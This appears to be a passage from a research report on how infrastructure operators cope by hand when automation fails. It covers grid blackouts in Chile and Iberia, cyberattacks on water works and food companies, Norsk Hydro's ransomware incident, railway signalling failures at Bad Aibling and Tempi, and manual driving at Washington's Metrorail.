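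After an attack, a crew member can read a meter correctly and still report a false value, because the attacker may have altered the device behind it. To deal with this problem, which the 2017 study mostly left aside, the RADICS researchers built sensors and emergency communications that did not rely on the utilities' own networks, and tools to find malicious software in substation equipment. In the exercises, the crews got power flowing, although the attackers undid some of their work. The crews had help from specialists and new tools, so the exercises provide little evidence of how an ordinary utility would manage by itself.

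### Chile, February 2025

Chile's national grid collapsed without any attack at 15:16 on 25 February 2025, cutting off all 11,066 MW of demand. In the same minute Transelec, the largest transmission company, lost SCADA, the computer system it uses to monitor and control its network. The main control system was in a building at the Cerro Navia substation, where the backup batteries failed and the emergency generator did not start automatically. Staff began starting the generator by hand at 15:20. They also tried to switch to a backup control centre at another substation, but the SCADA software would not start there, and Transelec had to call the manufacturer in the United States. SCADA came back at 17:39, 2 hours and 23 minutes after it failed.

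In *Comunicaciones durante el evento ocurrido en el SEN* (2025), a letter to Chile's national grid coordinator, Transelec denies that losing SCADA, its remote monitoring and control system, delayed the restoration. Transelec had staff at substations around the country who could operate the equipment locally, and it says they connected several power stations before SCADA returned. It used mobile and satellite telephones to stay in touch with the coordinator while its direct lines were down. It adds that the last customers got power back many hours after SCADA was working again.

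Chile's grid coordinator disagrees. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a presentation by one of its managers (Velar, 2025), lists the loss of Transelec's control system (SCADA), which Velar puts at three hours, as a cause of delay. The coordinator's *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025) gives the evidence. In Araucanía, in the south, Transelec had to open breakers across the dead network before anyone could energise it. Except at one substation, the coordinator could not see whether Transelec had done so until 17:39. Another transmission company reported that this delayed its own switching, which it finished only at 18:21.

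According to the coordinator's records, Transelec's remaining switching in Araucanía ran from 17:39 to 19:02. It may have started earlier, since the records could not include any switching from before SCADA returned. But Transelec was still opening breakers more than an hour after SCADA came back. One attempt to restart the area from a hydroelectric plant was held up from 18:22 to 18:54, until Transelec opened a single breaker. The lack of SCADA cannot directly explain that delay.

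Other companies caused delays too. A regional company twice connected lines not planned for that stage, and each time the sudden load tripped generators at the hydroelectric plant. Velar adds that other regional control centres lost their SCADA and that several black-start units failed to synchronise. Yet in the neighbouring Biobío area, the attempt that finally worked, at 20:09, began at the Ralco hydroelectric plant, whose substation sent no SCADA signals during the recovery.

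Transelec's crews probably kept working, but other companies probably lost time because nobody could confirm what those crews had done. This fits the eight American companies' prediction that steps needing coordination between many people would suffer most. It is harder to say how much time Chile lost, and both sides had reason to defend their conduct. The coordinator had asked Transelec to explain its failure, and Chile's electricity regulator later brought charges against the coordinator and eight companies, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F* (2025).

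Ordinary failures took down Transelec's SCADA. La Tercera reports that Quanta Technology, a consultancy hired by the coordinator, concluded that the required tests would have revealed the weakness in the building's power supply. The regulator fined two other companies, CGE Transmisión and Engie, for failing to maintain the backup installations for their SCADA, according to the Chilean outlet TVR. The coordinator has ordered Transelec to have staff operating 13 named substations locally within 30 minutes of any loss of SCADA. The systems that failed in Ukraine and Chile were conventional SCADA, and AI played no part in either restoration.

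### Voltage that rises faster than people can act

Spain's grid operators had a working control room on 28 April 2025 but could not connect enough shunt reactors in time to hold the voltage down. These reactors were a main tool for limiting voltage, and in Spain an operator had to decide on each one and order it connected or disconnected. Operators had disconnected some earlier that day, when the voltage dipped during swings in the grid (EPRI Journal, 2025). At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

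Operators had about a minute to notice that the voltage was rising, judge that it would continue to rise, choose a reactor and have it connected. The rise began at many places just after 12:32:00, and at 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Two larger losses followed within 20 seconds, and by 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

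Many solar and wind plants made the voltage rise worse because their owners had set them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. Absorbing reactive power holds the voltage down, so cutting output pushed the voltage up. A plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it generates. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in the last minute before the first trip, and at that ratio their absorption would have fallen by about 100 MVAr. On a 400 kV grid with 20,000 MVA of short-circuit power, this raises the voltage by 0.5%, or 2 kV. One large reactor could cancel that rise if someone connected it in time. Each plant that tripped on high voltage then removed more absorption, which pushed the voltage up further and tripped others.

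Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its reactors worked correctly and could never have replaced the continuous voltage control that some power stations were required to provide. The company operated the reactors, so it has an interest in this account, but other evidence supports the second claim. Bialek notes that only ten conventional plants were providing such control, few of them in the south, and that conventional generators delivered less than the rules required. The European investigators blame both the generators' performance and the manual reactors. They recommend that grid operators automate the reactors, and their simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) quotes Red Eléctrica's reply that it "did not fail" and was already carrying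 out many of the recommendations.

More spinning generators would not have given operators enough time to prevent the Iberian blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid even with much higher inertia. Spinning generators add inertia, which slows changes in frequency, but the problem that day was voltage.

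Chile's blackout two months earlier also involved high voltage. A faulty trip of a main line split the grid in two, and the southern part collapsed in about five seconds. The northern part, which had many solar and wind plants that did not control voltage, lasted about four minutes. That is long enough for an operator at a screen to do something useful, but not for a crew that has to drive to a substation. Transelec had already lost its SCADA, so its control room could not have switched any reactor in the north remotely.

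Solar farms, batteries and most new wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, the power electronics that turn their output into alternating current. An inverter can adjust reactive power far faster than a person or a mechanically switched reactor can, so a grid with many inverters can control its voltage well if their owners set them to respond to voltage changes. American rules already require all generators to run in automatic voltage control unless the grid operator instructs otherwise (NERC, 2025). The European investigators want generators to use this kind of control wherever possible, and Chile's coordinator plans to get it from solar and wind plants and batteries.

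As inverters replace large power stations, people can do less of a restart by hand. The telephone methods of the 2017 study work when a control room needs to reach a few dozen large power stations, each with its own voltage regulator and someone there to answer. Nobody can telephone hundreds of thousands of rooftop solar systems, and Spain's operators already struggled during their restart with small generators they could not control. A manual restart will depend more on settings that engineers chose and tested beforehand. Staff can still order a solar farm to aim for a different voltage or keep it disconnected until an island is strong enough, but the second-by-second control has to remain automatic.

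## What happened when water works, factories and food suppliers had to work manually?

Water works and food companies can store what they produce, so people working by hand have hours or days to act, while power grid operators have seconds. Since 2019, hackers have forced many water works and food companies to work manually. The systems that stopped were conventional controllers and ordinary business software, not AI.

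### Treating water by hand

The simplest water works is a well, a small treatment plant and a water tower. A pump lifts the water through the plant into the tower, and the tower's height supplies the pressure in the pipes, about one bar for every ten metres. Because the tower stores water, operators don't have to match pumping to demand minute by minute. A town of 1,700 people using 100 gallons each a day needs 170,000 gallons. A pump that delivers 300 gallons a minute can supply that in about nine and a half hours, so one person can start it in the morning and stop it in the evening, and the tower supplies the town overnight.

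Dosing the water with chemicals takes more care, because the amount depends on the flow:

solution per minute = water flow × dose / strength of solution

Water flowing at 300 gallons (1,136 litres) a minute needs about 2,270 milligrams of chlorine a minute for a dose of 2 milligrams per litre. A common bleach solution contains about 125 milligrams of chlorine per millilitre, so the dosing pump has to deliver 18 millilitres a minute. To check this, the operator lets the pump draw from a graduated tube for a minute and reads how far the level falls. The operator then takes a sample of treated water, adds a reagent that turns pink in chlorine, and measures the colour with a handheld meter.

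Mistakes are most likely when the flow changes, because the operator has to remember to adjust the dose, which a controller does automatically. If someone starts a second well pump and forgets to adjust the dosing pump, the same 18 millilitres goes into twice as much water, which halves the concentration. The water also spends half as long in the tank where the chlorine works. Disinfection depends roughly on concentration multiplied by time, so the water gets about a quarter of the intended treatment.

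River plants are harder to run by hand because, after heavy rain, operators also have to change the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle. To find the right dose manually, an operator stirs different amounts into jars of river water and chooses the dose that clears the water best. This jar test can take most of an hour, and the river may have changed again by then.

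In a small town, only one person may know the water system's routine. *Planning for Success and Security*, from RCAP, a US network that helps rural water systems, describes a case in which the regular operator was in hospital and a contractor had to help mix the chemicals and restart the feeds. Nobody had a usable manual to hand, so the contractor's best advice was to contact the operator in hospital.

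In larger networks, workers also have to travel between sites. These include booster stations, which raise the pressure for high ground, and lift stations, which pump sewage uphill and can overflow if they stop. If a city has 30 such sites and a worker needs 15 minutes to reach and check each one, a full round takes seven and a half hours. Checking every site every two hours would take four people on the road at all times, or about 16 people working ordinary weeks. Many towns have far fewer workers than that. McLaughlin (2026) interviewed one of the two operators who run both water and sewage in Cavendish, Vermont, for *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*

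### Attacks on water works

In November 2023, hackers shut down a pump at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, whose water authority serves about 22,000 people. The pump maintained water pressure in two townships on higher ground. The station sent an alarm and crews took control by hand, the authority's chairman told Paul (2023) in *Iranian-Linked Cyber Army Had Partial Control Of Aliquippa Water System*. Levy (2024), in *If you told me to list 10 things that would go wrong*, reported no effect on customers, but a later article by Paul, *Cyber Attack On Aliquippa Water Caused $20,000 In Damage*, mentions a brief effect on pressure in the two townships.

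The Aliquippa crews had an easy task. They had only one pump to run, and the treatment plant was unaffected because it was on a separate network. They were also in practice, because the plant dated from the 1930s and staff still did most of the treatment by hand. The authority was already building an $18.5 million replacement, which will probably give staff much less of that practice. Levy adds that some water authorities have no built-in manual backup.

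Minot, North Dakota, lost the SCADA control system at its water treatment plant, which supplies about 80,000 people, to ransomware on 14 March 2026. StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack* reports that staff used manual procedures for about 16 hours, until the city installed a replacement server. Staff already read the gauges by hand routinely, so they read them more often, and the water stayed safe.

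A ransomware attack in Arkansas City, Kansas, a town of about 12,000 people, caused a much longer disruption. It hit the treatment plant's main server on 22 September 2024, and the plant returned to regular operations 87 days later, on 18 December. According to the City of Arkansas City's *Arkansas City Water Treatement Facility Treturns to Regular Operations* (2024), residents had water throughout. The city staffed the plant round the clock, paid overtime and brought in retired operators and operators from elsewhere. It spent $163,751 on equipment, software, lawyers and investigators, and did not list the overtime separately. It also did not publish the number of staff or how many of the 87 days they worked the controls by hand, so the case is better evidence about staffing than about how long manual treatment can last.

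The largest wave of attacks came in late July 2026. Attackers reached PLCs that utilities had left exposed to the internet and changed the devices' addresses and passwords. CISA (2026) warned that this locked operators out. The agency later counted more than 100 water systems targeted that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists lost pressure and flooding among the effects of these attacks. The damage varied widely depending on what the programmable logic controller (PLC) did, which model it was and whether staff could switch to manual operation. At least one organisation found altered control programs at several sites. In that situation, using a hand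 switch that bypasses the PLC is safer than restarting it, because a restart might run the attacker's program again.

More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that the attack stopped both the well and the treatment plant in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people. For a time, residents had only the water in the tower, and the city asked them to use less water. Two accounts of the recovery may both be right. McLaughlin credits workers who took manual control of the pump. The mayor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes.

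Braham then left its plant disconnected from the internet. More than a week after the attack, its two public works employees were still running the plant on site, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The mayor said they were operating it manually "instead of remotely", which may mean only that they controlled the PLC from a screen inside the plant. Either way, one of them now has to be there for every adjustment.

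Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost contact with controllers that track tank levels, pressure, pumps and alarms over a cellular network. The city assigned extra staff to drive to lift stations and water towers and check them, its public works director told MPR News. Communications were back by the following afternoon, and the water supply was never interrupted. Maple Plain was under a local emergency for two days while its staff used contingency procedures, but service was not interrupted, according to the City of Maple Plain (2026). In Michigan, local operators dealt with the problem at nine systems, all of which kept running, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). The water authority in Coweta County, Georgia, lost contact with its controllers and shut down its automation as a precaution, WSB-TV reported.

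Clayton County, near Atlanta, did worse. A pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and some customers had low pressure or no water until about 4 a.m. The authority told customers to boil their water until tests cleared it the next day, according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*. It later said a cyberattack may have been the cause. Any storage behind that station could not maintain normal supply to those customers for three hours, even at the time of day when people use least water.

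Few of these utilities have described how they trained for manual work. FlaWARN, a network of Florida utilities that help each other in emergencies, advises them in *Back to Basics August* (2022) to write one procedure for switching the whole system from SCADA to manual operation and to test staff on it regularly. It warns that operators who have used SCADA for years may not know what manual operation is.

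### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees in 40 countries, discovered ransomware across its network on 19 March 2019. The company shut down its servers and network links, and had to use handwritten notices to tell employees not to switch on their computers. It did not pay the ransom.

Most of Hydro's factories could keep working because their production equipment did not depend directly on the company's office network, according to Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator. The smelters, which make the metal, switched to manual operation, while several extrusion plants had to shut down, according to Moody's. Hydro's own history, *2019*, records that the bauxite, smelting, rolling and energy businesses kept production close to normal with a great deal of extra manual work. Extruded Solutions, the division that makes shaped aluminium parts, was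 affected most.

The difference comes from how many instructions each kind of plant needs. A smelter makes much the same metal every day. An extrusion plant pushes hot aluminium through a die, a steel tool with a shaped opening, and different orders need different dies. Hydro had more than 50,000 dies, and software told workers which one to use. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes technicians who had working presses but didn't know what to make. Staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to personal email accounts. At one plant they set up old computers from a storeroom to print the orders for the shop floor.

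Paper records helped a great deal, partly by luck. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* gives two examples. In Belgium, a sales manager had printed the whole order book a few hours before anyone noticed the attack, and the Lichtervelde site built its manual system on that printout. In Hamburg, the materials management team had an emergency plan with lists of 16,000 spare parts. Employees elsewhere took old reference manuals out of filing cabinets, and some sites called in retired staff, who had done the job before the software existed. Nobody seems to have measured how much the retired staff helped.

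A week after the attack, Hydro reported that most of its extrusion division was running at 70 to 80% of normal output, but its Building Systems unit, which makes windows, doors and façades, was almost at a standstill. After more than two weeks, some parts of the company were still working by hand at about 85% of their usual effectiveness, according to *Cyber Attack on Norsk Hydro* (2019), a blog post by the security supplier Awen Collective. Rebuilding the computer systems took weeks to months.

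Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales in Extruded Solutions, and that the first half of 2019 cost it 550 to 650 million. About half of the six-month cost therefore fell in the first week, before the workarounds were running properly. TWinFM's *Anatomy Of A Cyber Attack* (2019) puts the early loss at more than £25.5 million in under a week.

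### Food: orders, tills and lorries

Food companies have had the same trouble as Hydro's extrusion plants. They could usually still produce or store food, but they no longer knew who wanted it, where it should go or how to take payment.

Coop, one of Sweden's largest supermarket chains, closed most of its roughly 800 shops on 3 July 2021 because a cyberattack had disabled its tills. The attack reached Coop indirectly, through software from the American company Kaseya that IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. One of those firms looked after Coop's tills. The shops still had staff, electricity and full shelves. Some reopened by letting customers scan and pay with a mobile phone app, which was another automated system. Restoring the tills shop by shop took about a week.

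JBS, the world's largest meat company, found on 30 May 2021 that attackers had broken into its North American and Australian servers. It halted its US beef plants, and the US Department of Agriculture estimated that all American meatpackers together slaughtered 22% fewer cattle on 1 June than a week earlier. People do much of the cutting in a meat plant with knives, so that work could have continued. But a plant that can't label, trace and ship its meat soon runs out of cold storage, which is probably why it made sense to halt. JBS had all its plants running again by 3 June, said it had lost less than one day's production and paid the attackers $11 million. It recovered by restoring its computers quickly, so the case provides little evidence about manual fallback.

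United Natural Foods took systems offline after finding an intrusion on 5 June 2025. The wholesaler supplies more than 30,000 shops and other outlets in North America, including Whole Foods. Its warehouses still had food, and staff used workarounds to ship some of it, but many shops had empty shelves. The company restored its main ordering and invoicing systems about three weeks later. It told investors that the attack would cut sales by $350 to $400 million, or four to five days of sales for a company that sells about $32 billion a year.

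The Japanese drinks company Asahi had the longest disruption. Ransomware stopped its ordering and shipping in Japan on 29 September 2025, and many of its factories halted too. Its six breweries restarted on 2 October, but shipping problems continued, and a brewery can run only until its warehouse is full. Employees took orders by telephone, by fax and in person, and wrote them out by hand. Asahi gave priority to a few leading beers. In October its beer sales were more than 90% of their level a year earlier, while soft drink sales were about 60%. Electronic ordering returned in December, but the company did not expect normal deliveries until February 2026.

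Farms cannot pause work until automation is restored, because animals still need care. A milking robot serves roughly 60 cows, which walk in when they choose. If a worker with a portable milking machine needs six minutes for each cow, milking them all once takes six hours, and cows normally need milking twice a day. A barn built around robots may have no milking parlour. Poultry farmers have even less time to respond, because birds can suffocate soon after the fans stop in hot weather. They therefore rely on standby generators and side curtains that drop open.

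In 2024, attackers encrypted the computer that collected data from a farmer's milking robot in the Swiss canton of Zug. The robot went on milking, but the farmer lost the readings on each cow's health. A calf died in the womb, and the farmer realised too late to save the cow. Someone who watched the animals closely every day might have noticed without the data, but the robot had made much of that daily contact unnecessary.

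### Why some cases went better than others

| Case | Length of disruption | Supply in the meantime | Hardest part of working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minot | 16 hours | Normal | Reading gauges more often |
| Arkansas City | Up to 87 days | Normal | Staffing the plant day and night |
| Braham | About 90 minutes offline, then over a week on site | Tower water, then normal | Two staff for everything |
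| Clayton County | About 3 hours | Some customers without water | Responding at night |
| Hydro's extrusion plants | Weeks | 70 to 80% in most units after a week | Matching orders to dies |
| United Natural Foods | About three weeks | Four to five days of sales lost | Processing orders |
| Asahi | Over two months | Beer above 90% in October, soft drinks about 60% | Taking orders and shipping |

Every success required equipment that people could work by hand, but the equipment alone did little to determine the outcome. Hydro's presses and Coop's shops, for example, were in good order. Practice mattered more at Aliquippa and Minot, where staff already did part of the job by hand every day. In Arkansas City, the number of staff mattered most.

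The amount of coordination needed explains most of the gap between the water works and the food companies. An operator filling a water tower makes a handful of decisions a day, and every customer gets the same product through the same pipes. A wholesaler has to decide which of thousands of products goes on which lorry to which shop. Suppose 30,000 shops each order 100 products. If a clerk needs ten seconds to copy each of the three million order lines, copying alone takes more than 8,000 hours, or about a thousand people working a full day. More clerks would help only up to a point, since they would all need to know what was still in stock. Companies can reduce the work by offering fewer products, as Asahi did, and a wholesaler could send every shop a standard load. Shoppers would still get food, but with less choice.

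The water works also had help that might not be available in a wider emergency. Electricity and telephones were working, and the attackers had left most neighbouring utilities alone. Arkansas City could borrow operators because other towns could spare them. The 100 or so systems targeted in July 2026 were fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 152,000 public drinking water systems in the United States, by American University's count. Governments now advise operators to prepare for months of isolation. Among these water works, only Arkansas City had a disruption of comparable length, and it had outside help throughout.

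The public record probably makes manual operation look more successful than it is. Minnesota law keeps individual cyberattack reports private, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*, so most of what the public knows comes from towns that chose to speak. A town that kept its water running has good reason to announce it. The FBI's notice mentions flooding, but none of the water works described here has reported any, so at least one other utility fared worse and has said much less about it.

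## How do railways run when signalling or automatic driving fails?

When a railway's control system fails, staff can make the line safe within a minute or two by stopping every train. The danger comes when they start moving trains again without the equipment that normally keeps them apart.

Signalling keeps trains apart. Detectors on the track register which stretch of line each train occupies, and an *interlocking* (a set of relays or a computer) keeps a signal at red if the route beyond it is occupied or conflicts with another route. *Train protection* brakes a train whose driver passes a red signal. Automatic driving only takes over the driver's task of accelerating the train and stopping it at the platform.

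If automatic driving fails, a driver who has kept up manual driving can take over at close to normal speed. If signalling fails, the driver can't see far enough ahead to replace it. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,240 metres to stop from 150 km/h, much further than its headlights reach.

### Grades of automation

The railway industry uses five *grades of automation*.

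| Grade | Normal running | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver runs on sight, as on a street tram | Already manual |
| 1 | A driver drives, guided by signals and usually backed by train protection | Staff permit each movement by voice or in writing |
| 2 | The system drives between stations, and a driver in the cab handles departures and emergencies | The driver drives, as at grade 1 |
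| 3 | No driver in the cab, but an attendant aboard | The attendant drives from a panel, usually slowly |
| 4 | No staff aboard | The control room moves the train remotely, or staff travel to it |

At grade 4, when the control room can't clear a failure remotely, the operator needs enough staff to reach the trains and drive them by hand. Suppose 40 trains have stopped and ten people are available to drive them. If each person needs 20 minutes to reach a train and ten minutes to bring it to a platform, clearing the line takes two hours, and some passengers spend most of that time in a tunnel.

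### Moving trains without signals

Railways call running without normal signalling *degraded working*. Staff first stop the trains, then find out where they all are. Under the German rules, a signaller checks that the last train has passed a fixed point beyond the section, that it still carries its tail marker (so no wagons were left behind), and that the signal protecting it is at red. If the signaller can't confirm this, the next driver must run on sight, slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track. Stopping from 40 km/h takes about 110 metres, including two seconds to react.

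When signalling fails, staff let only one train at a time into each section of track. Washington's rulebook calls this kind of section an absolute block. In Greece, the station master telephones the next staffed station to confirm that the line is clear, then gives the driver a written form or a numbered spoken message, which the driver should repeat back.

Someone must also set the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, and make sure they can't move while a train is passing over them. At Larissa in Greece in February 2023, one set of points no longer responded to the control panel. At 22:46 the station master sent a worker to move it, and at 22:57 heard that it was ready, while an intercity train slowly approached the station.

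Capacity falls because each train has to wait for the one ahead to clear the whole section:

trains per hour = 60 / (minutes to run through the section + minutes to pass messages)

The staffed stations north of Larissa were 47.5 km apart. A train at 150 km/h covers that distance in 19 minutes, and exchanging messages adds two minutes, for a total of 21. The table compares this with a line whose signals let trains follow 5 km apart, and with a metro whose stations are 1.5 km apart, allowing half a minute at each platform and a minute for messages.

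| Case | Minutes per train | Trains per hour each way |
|---|---|---|
| Main line, signals working | 2 | 30 |
| Main line, one train per 47.5 km at 150 km/h | 21 | 2.9 |
| Main line, one train per 47.5 km at 40 km/h | 73 | 0.8 |
| Metro, signals working | 2 | 30 |
| Metro, one train per 1.5 km at 25 km/h | 5.1 | 12 |

Even 12 trains an hour each way may be more than a metro's control room can manage. On a line with 25 stations, they would need 600 spoken permissions an hour. If each takes 30 seconds, including the time to repeat it, five controllers would have to talk without a pause. A metro is therefore likely to run a few shuttle trains or close part of the line.

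### Washington's 15 years of manual driving

Washington's Metrorail opened in 1976 with grade 2 automation, meaning trains drove automatically with a driver in each cab. In November 1995, its managers barred drivers from taking over by hand, even in bad weather. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that they did this through a notice to controllers, bypassing the normal checks on rule changes. Seven weeks later, an automatic train failed to stop on a snowy track, and its driver died when it hit a parked train.

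Washington's Metrorail gave up automatic driving after a crash near Fort Totten in 2009 that killed nine people. The signalling had failed to detect a train, according to WTOP (2019), a local radio station, and automatic driving was not the cause. Driving by hand couldn't protect against that fault because drivers depended on the same train detection, which the agency spent years repairing.

Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024 and to the whole system by June 2025. The change resembles a natural experiment because the same railway ran manually and then automatically, and its lines switched on different dates.

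Passing a red signal is the most serious incident measured, because the train may collide with another. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which regulates the system, counted 9 such overruns in 2023 (WMSC, 2024), 14 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (WMSC, 2026). WMATA, the agency that runs Metrorail, reported in its *ATO Update* (2025) that in almost six months, trains passed no red signals on the automatic Red Line and three on the lines still driven by hand.

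That is weak evidence. If the Red Line runs about a quarter of the trains, three overruns elsewhere would suggest about one there, and the Red Line would have none by chance more than a third of the time. Overruns also continued after every line became automatic. WMSC (2026) reports six between January and 8 April 2026, about 1.8 a month, compared with one a month in 2025. These totals include maintenance vehicles and movements in yards, which automatic driving does not cover.

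Automatic trains were worse at stopping in the right place. WMSC (2025) counted 538 station overruns from January to late October 2025, when most trains ran automatically, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024. In April 2025 the regulator blocked the expansion of automatic operation beyond the Red Line after 217 overruns, about 38% of them by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*.

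Metro's general manager, Randy Clarke, replied that station overruns affect reliability, not safety. He said the Red Line's 30 overruns in April meant it was 99.99% reliable (WTOP, *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines*, 2025). Drivers caused some of them by pressing a button that cancels the automatic station stop, and one condition of approval is that Metro disable this button on its newest trains (WMSC, 2025). Clarke is right that overshooting a platform is normally much less dangerous than passing a red signal, but a driver who opens the doors after overshooting could put passengers at risk.

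The Red Line's end-to-end time fell from 70 minutes to 66, and then to 62. WMATA expected to save about $7 million in a year by providing the same service with fewer trains. It later put the gain for the average trip at 4%. Automation doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the regulator allowed trains to run faster at the same time (WMSC, 2025). Even if it did, going back to manual driving would slow the Red Line by about a tenth, far less than a railway slows when its signals fail.

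WMATA planned a classroom day and four hours in simulators to prepare drivers for automatic operation, with training on changing modes and bad weather (WMATA, *Rail Operations and Safety Update*). Drivers still take over on slippery track, near work crews, in yards and when trains in both directions share one track (WMSC, 2024). In the first full quarter with every line automatic, trains made 84% of their stops in automatic mode (WMATA, *Service Excellence Report FY2026 Q1*). Drivers therefore get less practice than before, and much of their remaining practice outside the yards comes in difficult conditions.

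### Bad Aibling: overriding a signal that was right

On 9 February 2016, two trains collided head-on on a single-track line at Bad Aibling in Bavaria. Grippenkoven, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues report 12 dead and 90 injured in *Maßnahmen gegen menschliche Fehler im Bahnbetrieb*. The fullest account is *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), by Germany's rail accident investigator, the BEU.

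The trains should have passed each other at Kolbermoor, the next station. The signaller wrongly believed they would pass at Bad Aibling and cleared the train at Kolbermoor to leave. He then realised they should pass at Kolbermoor, but forgot that he had already given the train there a green signal. When he tried to send the other train out of Bad Aibling, the interlocking correctly kept that train's signal at red.

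The signaller took this for a technical fault. He tried to release the block with an override, but it had no effect. If he had used the override with the button for the opposite direction, it would have turned the signal at Kolbermoor back to red. He then switched on the *substitute signal*, a light that allows a driver to pass a red signal, and did the same at the next signal along the line. He skipped the proper check that the line was clear and did not tell the driver to run on sight.

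The train left Kolbermoor at 06:45:02, and the collision happened less than two minutes later. The signaller had realised the danger and made two emergency calls, but he pressed the wrong key both times, so the calls went to neighbouring signallers and track workers instead of the drivers.

He had been playing a game on his phone for about 22 of the 31 minutes before 06:41. A human-factors study that the Technical University of Braunschweig did for the investigators concluded that the game contributed directly to his confusion about the meeting place. Overwork did not contribute, since he was busy only about half the time. The equipment also had shortcomings. The panel had no indicator for the permitted direction of travel, although a 1984 instruction had told the railway to add one when funds allowed, and the keys for the two emergency calls were easy to confuse.

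The interlocking was preventing the collision until the signaller overrode it. Overriding it was a normal part of the job, which may be why doing so did not alarm him. Signallers there had used the substitute signal ten other times in the previous three months, and BEU found a plausible reason for each.

### Tempi: manual working as the normal state

On 28 February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on at Tempi, north of Larissa, killing 57 people. *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025), by Greece's accident investigator EODASAAM, describes a railway where staff had done much of the work by hand for years. Most control panels in the area had stopped working by 2014. The signal for trains leaving Larissa northwards always showed red because the new signalling was unfinished, so station masters had to order every driver to pass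 it.

That evening the station master turned a pair of points to let a local train in. He later set the route for the intercity train by turning individual keys, although the panel had an automatic method that would have positioned all the points correctly. He had used the automatic method for the same train on the previous four nights. He forgot to turn back the pair he had moved for the local train, and the intercity train went onto the track for southbound traffic.

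Staff had several more chances to notice the mistake. The station master told the driver by radio to pass the red signal. The driver answered "Thank you very much" without repeating the order, and the station master did not ask him to. At the points, the drivers could see the train changing tracks, but they did not stop to ask why. Trains often ran on the opposite track because of breakdowns, and theirs had just done so south of Larissa. The panel showed the train on the wrong track for a little over a minute, but anyone using the telephone or radio had his back to that part of the panel.

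The two trains then ran towards each other for about ten minutes, the passenger train at about 150 km/h. Nobody in a control room was watching that stretch, and the line had no working train protection. The railway had no rule for lowering the speed limit when signalling was out of service. Running on sight would have turned a 19-minute journey into one of more than an hour, but would probably have let the drivers stop.

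The station master had passed his exams about a month earlier, and experienced colleagues said it takes a year or more to become confident in the job. He was alone from about 22:20 because the railway planned for one person at night, when fewer trains ran, but that evening several late trains arrived together. Between 22:45 and 23:15 he dealt with 50 calls and radio messages, an average of one every 36 seconds. At the end of 2022 the railway had 133 permanent station masters for the 409 posts in its organisation chart, though the investigators doubt that the chart still fits today's traffic. About 70 temporary recruits started work in January 2023.

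At Bad Aibling, the equipment worked and the signaller had time, so his conduct explains most of the accident. At Tempi, the station master made what the investigators call a common human error, and the railway had few safeguards to catch it. A system that kept signals at red for a wrongly set route, or braked a train on an occupied track, would probably have prevented the collision. More staff might also have prevented it, but only if one of them had been looking at the panel. Both railways used conventional automation, with no AI.

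### Keeping people in practice

Like pilots, drivers on automatic lines need to practise driving by hand, because they can lose skill while the system drives. London Underground and some Japanese metros therefore have drivers take some trips by hand, usually at quiet times. On driverless systems such as Vancouver's SkyTrain, attendants learn to drive from a panel at the front of the train. It is harder to establish how often each operator requires this practice and whether it is often enough.

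Driving every day doesn't guarantee competence. While Washington's Metrorail trains were driven manually, WMSC (2022) found no documented criteria for judging whether trainees could do safety-critical tasks. WMSC's *Metrorail's noncompliance with its train operator certification requirements* (2024) reports that Metrorail was assigning people to drive who had not met its own requirements.

The German and Greek investigations give better evidence about training intervals, though they concern signalling staff. Greek station masters had no structured training after they qualified. The Bad Aibling signaller had met every requirement: a test every two years, at least 12 lessons a year and annual practice with the emergency call. But he had practised only the call to train drivers, in calm conditions, and on the day of the accident he pressed the key for the other emergency call.

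The Braunschweig researchers therefore recommended more realistic practice, including using the substitute signal under the pressure of a real disruption. They also wanted trainers to explain the reason for each rule. The German rulebook lacked an important instruction for signallers to begin by finding out why a signal would not clear.

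## How well do pilots and air traffic controllers keep their manual skills?

Airline pilots, like drivers on automatic railway lines, spend most of their working time supervising automation. They are easier to study than train drivers because a flight simulator can record every control movement and every departure from the planned path. Several research groups have switched off the automation in simulators to see how well working pilots fly without it. The automation in these studies was conventional and did not use AI.

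### What the cockpit automation does

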